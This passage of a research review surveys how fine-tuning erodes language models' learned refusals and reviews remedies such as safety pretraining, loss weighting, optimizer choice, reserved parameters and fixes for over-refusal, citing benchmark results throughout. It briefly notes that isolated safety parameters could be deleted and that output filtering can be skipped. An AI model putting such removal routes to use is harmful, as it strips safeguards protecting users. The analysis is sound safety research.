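| Llama 3 8B | Natural | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 points | 61% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that natural responses improve both safety and its retention. The models trained on them were safer both before and after fine-tuning, but the evidence on retention is mixed. On Qwen, the harmful rate rose slightly more with natural responses than with fixed refusals, so the final advantage came from starting safer. Mistral lost nearly all of its safety with fixed refusals and most of it with natural responses, but its harmful rate rose by almost the same amount in both cases. Only Llama clearly lost its safety more slowly with natural responses. Measured by the share of safe answers kept, natural responses did better in all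 three models, though only modestly on Qwen.

The researchers also tried the ordinary answers of an instruction-tuned model, many of them conventional refusals. On Qwen and Mistral, these were more durable than either fixed or natural responses, with the harmful rate rising by 17.3 points on Qwen and 54.9 on Mistral. Each model also had its own safety dataset, so the difference between Llama and the others may come from the data.

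A follow-up test supports the retention claim, but again only for Llama. After continued training on school math problems, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the model with fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the one with natural responses. With preference training (DPO) instead, natural responses did not consistently improve retention. Harmful answers rose less for one of three models and more for the other two.

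The clearest evidence that naturalness helps preserve safety comes from a variation on the preference training in which the models began at similar levels of safety. Zhang and colleagues chose among safe responses written by the model itself, according to how probable they were under the original model. Harmful answers rose from 14.8% to 58.6% with the most probable responses, and from 12.9% to 65.8% with the least probable. The increase was smaller with the most probable responses, but the difference was small compared with the loss of safety in both cases.

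Length is a possible confounder in the main comparison. The natural responses for Llama averaged 117 words, many times longer than a stock refusal, so each one gave the model more text to learn from. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effects of length, variety and dependence on the request. Still, their results are consistent with Huang, Chen and Dong's finding that a refusal learned as one fixed phrase tends to be easier to remove. This suggests that a model may be more likely to lose a refusal it has learned narrowly.

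### Choosing fine-tuning examples by gradient

Choosing which examples to fine-tune on can also reduce the loss of safety behaviors, because some harmless examples weaken those behaviors much more than others. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, 2026) ranked the 15,000 examples in Dolly, another instruction dataset, by the size of the gradient each produced in an aligned model. They then fine-tuned on 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 near the middle or 3,000 chosen at random.

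| Examples used | Qwen 2.5 7B, unsafe answers | Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Middle | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with large gradients had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 55 for the middle group. Many were classification tasks or questions about a given passage, and the subjects were not unusual or sensitive. Aligned models tend to write long answers, so they give a very short one a low probability, which produces a large gradient. Stock refusals also had large gradients because they too were unlike what the model would have written.

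Bach and colleagues see this as elasticity at the level of single examples. Training on the examples with large gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions, and further from their aligned versions, than training on the middle group. For Llama, however, the move toward the pretrained model was partial at most, because the fine-tuned model's predictions were still much closer to the aligned model's (a divergence of 0.14) than to the pretrained model's (0.51).

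A simpler reading is that examples do damage roughly in proportion to how much they change the model. In a longer experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three models on general instructions, math, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better than the middle group, but lowered scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. These are the average rates of unsafe answers over the four stages:

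| Model | All examples | Random selection | Middle gradients | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

Compared with training on all the examples, training on the middle group gave about the same average score on the new tasks for Llama and higher average scores for the two Qwen models. The method added 51% overhead to training, and the results varied widely between stages.

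Bach and colleagues also tried clipping, which limits the size of each update's gradient. It reduced Qwen 2.5's unsafe answers only to 31.2%, so they conclude that the problem lies in particular examples and not just in the size of the updates. However, the optimizer they used rescales gradients even without clipping, which weakens this test.

Guo and colleagues selected examples by the direction of their gradients instead of the size. They used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Llama still gave unsafe answers to 53% to 71% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Avoiding the examples that conflicted most with safety helped in most cases, but the models lost refusals even without them.

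### Erased or dormant

Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 instructions, and 50 were enough after 5,000. If fine-tuning had taken over the capacity that refusal used, teaching the model to refuse again should have taken about as much training as it did the first time. Even without further training, starting the model's answer with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model trained on the larger safety set, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained on the smaller set.

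Guo and colleagues also decoded the model's intermediate layers into words. Before fine-tuning, refusal words became more likely than compliance words in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the likelihood of refusal words still rose through those layers, but that of compliance words rose earlier and further. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact but disrupts the connection between that recognition and the output.

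The recovery results need some caution, because a few examples can also teach crude refusal to a model that has lost a more careful kind. Guo and colleagues checked that the restored models still did well on most knowledge tests, but those tests do not measure whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests that look harmful.

Huang, Chen and Dong trained models on safe answers for different lengths of time, then reversed the training until every model was about as safe as at the start. When they trained the models on the safe answers again, those with more initial training relearned them faster. The models had behaved alike before this retraining, so the difference must have come from something the first round left in the weights. Elasticity does not explain this, since under that account models equally close to their original behavior should relearn at the same speed.

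This is fairly strong evidence that fine-tuning often suppresses refusals without erasing what the model learned, and therefore that limited capacity is not the main cause of these losses. Bad behavior persists in the same way. After Huang, Chen and Dong used good answers to correct models with emergent misalignment, a few steps of training on the bad answers brought the misbehavior back.

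## Attempts to correct the imbalance

Later training often suppresses refusals that a model has already learned, but some items are too rare for a model to learn well. Researchers have tried to help models learn such items by changing the data, the loss, the optimizer or the parameters available for these items. They have tested only some of these remedies on safety behaviors.

| What changes | Remedy | Tested on |
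|---|---|---|
| Data | Training on fewer facts, or adding compact versions | Facts about people |
| Data | Putting safety text into pretraining | Refusals and choices between aligned and misaligned actions |
| Loss | Giving rare examples more weight | Mostly image classes |
| Loss | Training only the tokens that signal a refusal | Refusals |
| Optimizer | Using Adam or Muon instead of plain gradient descent | Rare words and facts |
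| Parameters | Reserving some for rare classes | Image generation |
| Parameters | Confining chosen text to set parameters | Removing dangerous knowledge |

### Raising the frequency of each fact

Increasing a dataset's share of the training mixture leaves less room for everything else. Gu and colleagues looked for ways to make each biography appear more often without increasing the biographies' total share. The simplest was to remove some biographies while keeping that share the same.

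They tried this with a 410-million-parameter model. Even when the full set of 1.28 million biographies made up 30% of the training data, the model recalled almost none of them, and its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by 2.09%, slightly more than the 2% they were willing to accept. They then trained on random subsets of the biographies, in mixtures that kept the drop within 2%.

| Biographies kept | Recall across the full set | Recall among those kept (calculated) |
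|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.5% | 94% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% | 71% |
| 62.5% | near zero | near zero |

The model learned facts about roughly half a million people from the best subset, compared with almost none from the complete data. But keeping slightly more biographies brought recall back to near zero, and a developer would need trial runs to find that threshold.

Their second method keeps all the biographies and adds short versions. They tested it on real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, condensing each into a line with the person's name, birth date and occupation. They then continued the pretraining of a 410-million-parameter model, with biographies making up 10% of the mixture. When the short lines had a tenth as many tokens as the original biographies, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned 4 times as many facts. At three tenths, each fact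 appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. The model also learned 4 times as many facts when they kept only half of the biographies and added no short lines. These multiples start from a low base, and the short lines help only with the three details they contain.

The equivalent for safety data would be to cover fewer kinds of harmful request with more examples of each. If 100,000 safety examples cover 10,000 kinds of request, ten times each, cutting the list to 1,000 kinds would allow 100 examples of each. This could help if refusals behave like separate facts, but the model would then have no examples of the other 9,000 kinds, and failing to learn a kind of harm is worse than failing to learn a birthday. If refusal works more like a rule, a shorter list would probably just make the rule narrower.

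Compact rewriting seems more promising. A short explanation of why a type of help is dangerous applies to many requests, whatever language or story surrounds them. Adding such explanations to the training data would make the principle more frequent without repeating any single example more often. Nobody appears to have tested whether this lowers the threshold for learning to refuse.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried something similar for a different purpose. Between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents about the model spec, a developer's description of how the model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning then generalized to different values, depending on how the documents explained the intended behavior. The method also substantially reduced misaligned behavior in agents. So explanations can affect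 how far a model generalizes from later examples, and a model that learns refusal narrowly doesn't generalize far enough.

### Safety text in pretraining

A more direct approach is to put safety material into pretraining, so that refusal does not depend entirely on a small dataset added at the end of training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite harmful ones to explain the danger. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which one speaker declines a request, then rewrote those conversations as educational articles, which they call moral education.

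They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material. They then gave all the models the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and fine-tuned them on school math. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the math fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
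| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

Instruction tuning made all the models look about equally safe. Fine-tuning on math then nearly quadrupled the rate of harmful answers for the model pretrained on ordinary text, but raised it only slightly for the models with safety pretraining. In Maini and colleagues' figures, the refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral education lowered it by 5.1, although they describe moral education as the largest gain. Because they added the materials in a fixed order, the experiment cannot show how much each would lower the rate alone.

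The model trained only on the safest text did worst. That fits the idea that refusal relies on what a model has learned from ordinary writing about harm.

Tice and colleagues got a better result from filtering, but they removed different material. Removing most text about AI systems lowered their model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, compared with 9% when they added documents about well-behaved AI systems.

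Maini and colleagues also inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful text so that the model would learn to predict it there. During generation, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker. With the marker and the search, compliance after math fine-tuning fell to about 8%. Introducing the marker only in instruction tuning left compliance at about 30%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from filtering the model's output, and a user who can run the model without the search can avoid that filtering.

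Sam and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, varied when this safety text enters pretraining. After math fine-tuning, the safest models under ordinary sampling were those that had started on it after about 20% of pretraining. With the search, the safest were those that had started on it from the beginning. The extra safety text from an earlier start did not appear to make the models less useful. Average accuracy on seven ordinary benchmarks was 37.2% for the earliest start and 35.6% for the latest, and models that started earlier refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

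Tice and colleagues found lower benchmark scores when they added the documents. After post-training, their model averaged 49% on seven benchmarks without the documents, 45% with them throughout pretraining, and 47% with them only near the end. The largest drops were in everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55%, and easy science questions, from 85% to 74%. A four-point loss seems large for documents that made up about 1% of the tokens. The researchers suggest two other causes. The original data had been chosen to do well on several of these benchmarks, and adding documents changed the order of the data. They could not afford to repeat the runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

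The added documents still helped after ordinary post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with the documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them. The documents did not protect the model from emergent misalignment.

### Weighting the loss

Developers can also leave the data unchanged and multiply the loss on rare examples by a weight. If a model cannot fit everything, giving an example a weight of 14 has much the same effect on the objective as including it 14 times. This would help a rare fact about as much as making the model ten times larger, based on the relationship Gu and colleagues measured.

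Weighting works only while the model still makes errors. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 requests, of which 95 are harmless and 5 harmful. It minimizes its loss by refusing each with a probability of 5%. If the loss on the harmful requests is multiplied by 19, the best probability rises to 50%. But if the model can tell all 100 requests apart, it can answer or refuse each one correctly with near certainty, so the loss on every request is close to zero and multiplying it by 19 changes almost nothing.

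In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) found that importance weights shifted their image classifiers' decisions early in training, but the effect faded as the networks went on to fit all the data. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, presumably because it kept the networks from driving the loss to zero.

Later work changed the shape of the loss. An example's margin is how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. With the usual loss, the penalty for an example shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so adding about 3 to the margin offsets a weight of 19 (the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.9). That addition makes little difference once margins are large. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, used a loss that shrinks more slowly, as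 a power of the margin. In the simple case of a loss equal to 1 divided by the margin, a weight of 19 makes the rare example's margin about 4.4 times (the square root of 19) as large as a common one's, however long training continues.

Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021) also wanted rare classes to have wider margins. In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, they multiplied the model's scores by a different factor for each class.

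These studies used classifiers. In language models, the problem they address probably matters more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. During pretraining, a model sees most text once and never comes close to predicting all of it, so giving some examples more weight should continue to have an effect. During fine-tuning, developers may repeat a small safety dataset many times. Once the model reproduces those refusals almost perfectly, giving them more weight adds little, even if the model still fails on new kinds of harmful request.

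A refusal can depend almost entirely on its first few tokens, which is another problem for average loss. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) trained only on tokens that signal a refusal. They first added the refusal direction to the activations of a copy of the model, making a "teacher" that refused everything. They then compared the teacher with the original model to find the 50 tokens whose probability the refusal direction raised most consistently. The original model wrote its own answers to 100 harmful requests, and training moved its probabilities for those 50 tokens toward the teacher's.

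| Model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | General ability, before | General ability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6% | 63.2% |

The method reduced general ability only slightly, but the improvement was small for the Llama models. A competing method lowered harmful answers to 2.7% on Llama 3.2 3B but reduced general ability by nearly 6 points. All four models had already learned to refuse, so the experiment shows how to strengthen refusal with little loss of general ability, but not how to teach it. Because the teacher also refuses harmless requests, the method still needs to be tested on harmless requests that look harmful. None of these 12 benchmarks was designed to test that.

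### Optimizers and rare items

The optimizer affects how quickly a model learns rare items, even with the same data and loss. Suppose a word appears in a fraction q of the batches and some parameters matter only for that word. Their gradient is g when the word appears and zero otherwise, so it averages q × g. Plain gradient descent moves these parameters in proportion to that average, so the model learns a word that appears in one batch in 10,000 at 1/10,000 the speed of one that appears in every batch.

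Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients, which in this case is √q × g. The result is proportional to √q, so the rare word is learned only 100 times more slowly. This assumes that the word returns before its last gradient has faded from Adam's running averages. For rarer words, Adam still does better than gradient descent, but its advantage stops growing.

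In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that gradient descent reduced the loss on rare words much more slowly than on common ones, while Adam made more even progress. Rare words together make up a large part of any text, so the difference helps explain why language models train so much better with Adam. Image classifiers showed the same difference when the researchers gave the image classes frequencies like those of words.

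Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole weight matrices. An update to a matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength, and Muon makes the strengths roughly equal. If a common fact contributes a direction with strength 0.99 and a rare fact contributes an unrelated one with strength 0.01, Muon takes steps of about the same size for both. Adam adjusts each number in the matrix separately, so it can equalize the steps only if the two facts mostly affect different numbers.

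*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two optimizers on facts that appear at very different frequencies. Muon learned the common facts about as well as Adam and the rare ones better. The gain came mainly from the parts of the network that seem to store associations, including the MLP layers.

Neither study tested refusals. Adam may help refusals less than it helps rare words. Refusals share most of their parameters with other behaviors, whose gradients then dominate the average that Adam divides by. Muon could help more if refusals push the weights in a direction of their own, but it also strengthens weak directions that are only noise.

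Optimizers mainly change how fast a model learns. The threshold theory describes a model that has reached its lowest possible loss, where the optimizer should make no difference to what the model keeps. Real training stops earlier, so a better optimizer could still save behaviors that the model has room for but would otherwise learn too slowly. Spacing rare examples closely helped in the planted-task experiments, but it has a similar limit.

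### Reserving parameters

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Models for Class-Imbalanced Training Data via Capacity Manipulation*, reserved part of a network for rare classes. They worked with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. A trained model had similar loss on rare and common classes, but when they removed the smallest 10% of its parameters, the loss rose proportionally more on the rare ones. They concluded that most of the capacity had gone to common classes, leaving the weaker parameters for rare ones.

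Their method splits each weight matrix W into two parts:

W = W_g + BA

The general part, W_g, is the same size as the original matrix. The method reserves the other part, BA, for rare classes. BA is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so it can hold only a limited number of independent directions.

An extra loss term controls what each part learns by comparing the full network's output with that of W_g alone. For common classes, it rewards similar outputs, so that W_g can handle those classes by itself. For rare classes, it rewards different outputs, which forces the model to store what it learns about those classes in BA. With two classes at a ratio of 100 to 1, the formulas give similarity a weight of 1.98 and difference a weight of 0.02 for the common class, and the reverse for the rare one. After training, the program adds BA to W_g, so the finished model is no larger or slower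 than usual.

The researchers measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. These are the results on two sets of small photographs in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest:

| Method | 100 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion model | 10.16 | 10.70 |
| Earlier method for rare classes (CBDM) | 10.05 | 8.23 |
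| CBDM with split matrices but no extra loss term | 10.23 | 8.32 |
| Capacity Manipulation | 7.52 | 7.73 |

Splitting the matrices alone did not help, so the gain depends on directing rare classes to the reserved part. Results for common classes did not get worse. On a set of faces with 100 women for every man, FID improved from 16.4 to 12.8 for men and from 7.1 to 6.8 for women.

Hong and colleagues also derived how often the common class is expected to dominate an update. This happens more often as the imbalance and the total amount of data grow, and less often when the classes are similar, because updates that help the common class then also help the rare one. By this reasoning, refusals should need reserved parameters less than an unrelated task would, because they share so much with ordinary text.

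Researchers have also routed chosen data to specific parameters in language models, but usually so that they can delete what those parameters learn. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues blocked selected gradients so that chosen examples changed only chosen parts of a network. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Anthropic describes a related method that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters so that developers can easily remove it after training.

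The same technique could in principle reserve parameters for refusals and protect them from later updates. But anyone with access to the weights could then delete those parameters, just as developers delete the dangerous knowledge. Refusals that depend on parameters the model also needs for other behaviors are harder to remove without damaging those behaviors.

### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

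Any remedy that strengthens refusal can also cause over-refusal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain how refusal spreads. When a model trains on a harmful request x with a refusal y as the answer, the effect on another request x′ is approximately

change in log probability at x′ = −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

where η is the step size and G is the error the model still makes on the harmful request. A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log probability. K compares how the parameters influence the scores for the two requests, and it is large when the same changes to the weights affect both. If "How do I kill a Python process?" has a high K with requests about killing people, each lesson in refusing those requests also makes the model more likely to refuse the programming question.

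The formula also shows why weighting the loss cannot solve this. Giving harmful requests ten times the weight makes G ten times larger, so the effect on the harmless request also becomes ten times larger.

To test the account, Lu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models handled more than 90% of harmful requests safely, but all three also refused over 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful. K between harmful requests and these harmless ones was high at the start and hardly changed during training, so ordinary safety training had not taught the models to separate the two.

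A remedy called DCR adds a short stage before safety training. This stage uses 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that look harmful to train the model's early and middle layers to represent the two groups differently. The table compares DCR with standard safety training and with the simpler remedy of adding the harmless examples to the safety data. The harmless requests in the table come from OR-Bench, which was not used in training.

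| Model | Measure | Standard | Harmless examples added | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Harmless requests answered | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Harmful requests handled safely | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Harmless requests answered | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Harmful requests handled safely | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Harmless requests answered | 59% | 59% | 85% |
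| Llama 3 8B | Harmful requests handled safely | 93% | 91% | 91% |

DCR added no parameters, so these models already had enough capacity to separate the two kinds of request much better than they did after standard training. However, the extra stage lowered Llama's score on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%, and for both larger models, an AI judge preferred the standard model's answers to DCR's slightly more often than not.

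Repetitive refusals may make the spread worse. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured how varied the answers are in three safety datasets. Distinct two-word sequences made up 4.8%, 10.3% and 15.2% of all two-word sequences in these datasets, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on mixtures with increasing shares of safety data. The model wrongly refused 63% of the harmless requests in XSTest when the mixture contained no safety data, 74% when a tenth of it was safety data, 84% at four tenths, and 97% when it was all safety data.

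The 63% starting point is strange, because if the model refused that often without any safety data, most of its false refusals must have had another cause. The paper calls its measure the "precision" of rejecting harmless prompts, so it may not be a simple refusal rate. The rise is still informative about the amount of safety data, but not about repetition, because the researchers did not compare repetitive and varied refusals at the same share of safety data.

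They also found that, with more safety data, the model's activations varied mostly along a few directions. Adding a loss term that discouraged this in the middle layers cut false refusals by 35 points, and the model still rejected 98% of unsafe prompts.

### The safety tax

Safety training can also damage unrelated abilities, a loss known as the safety tax. It is especially severe in models that reason at length before answering. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on three small safety datasets, its average score on four tests of math, science and general reasoning fell from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%.

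DGR is a method based on the suspicion that the safety examples were too unlike the model's own writing because other models had written them. It has the model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. A filter detects rewrites that ramble or comment on the task and replaces them with the original text.

| Training data | Version | Reasoning score | Safe responses, average | Safe responses to jailbreaks |
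|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.8% | 38.3% | 48.8% |
| DirectRefusal | Original | 18.5% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| DirectRefusal | Rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| STAR-1 | Original | 40.7% | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| STAR-1 | Rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| R1-ACT | Original | 21.1% | 98.4% | 100% |
| R1-ACT | Rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% | 100% |

Rewriting the examples recovered a little over half of the loss for two of the three datasets. It helped much less with STAR-1, where the original data had done less damage. With DirectRefusal, it also weakened resistance to jailbreaks, and a model with 32 billion parameters had the same trade-off. That model's reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original examples and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones, while safe responses to jailbreaks went from 91.6% to 82.0%. The rewritten examples presumably work because they require smaller changes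 to the model, like the natural safety responses that sometimes lasted longer in fine-tuning.

Another result from Xie and colleagues makes it unlikely that the tax arises because refusal takes over capacity that reasoning had been using. They repeated the DirectRefusal experiment with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen original weights in 4 bits. Training on the original examples left the model's safe responses at 38.3%. Training on the rewritten ones raised safe responses to 98.7%, and the reasoning score was 59.2%, slightly higher than before training. The matrices that LoRA adds are small compared with the model, so the model evidently had room for both abilities. The loss of reasoning ability in the other runs probably came from how far training moved the weights. However, the researchers did not report how often this model refused harmless requests, so it may have learned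 only the crude form of refusal.
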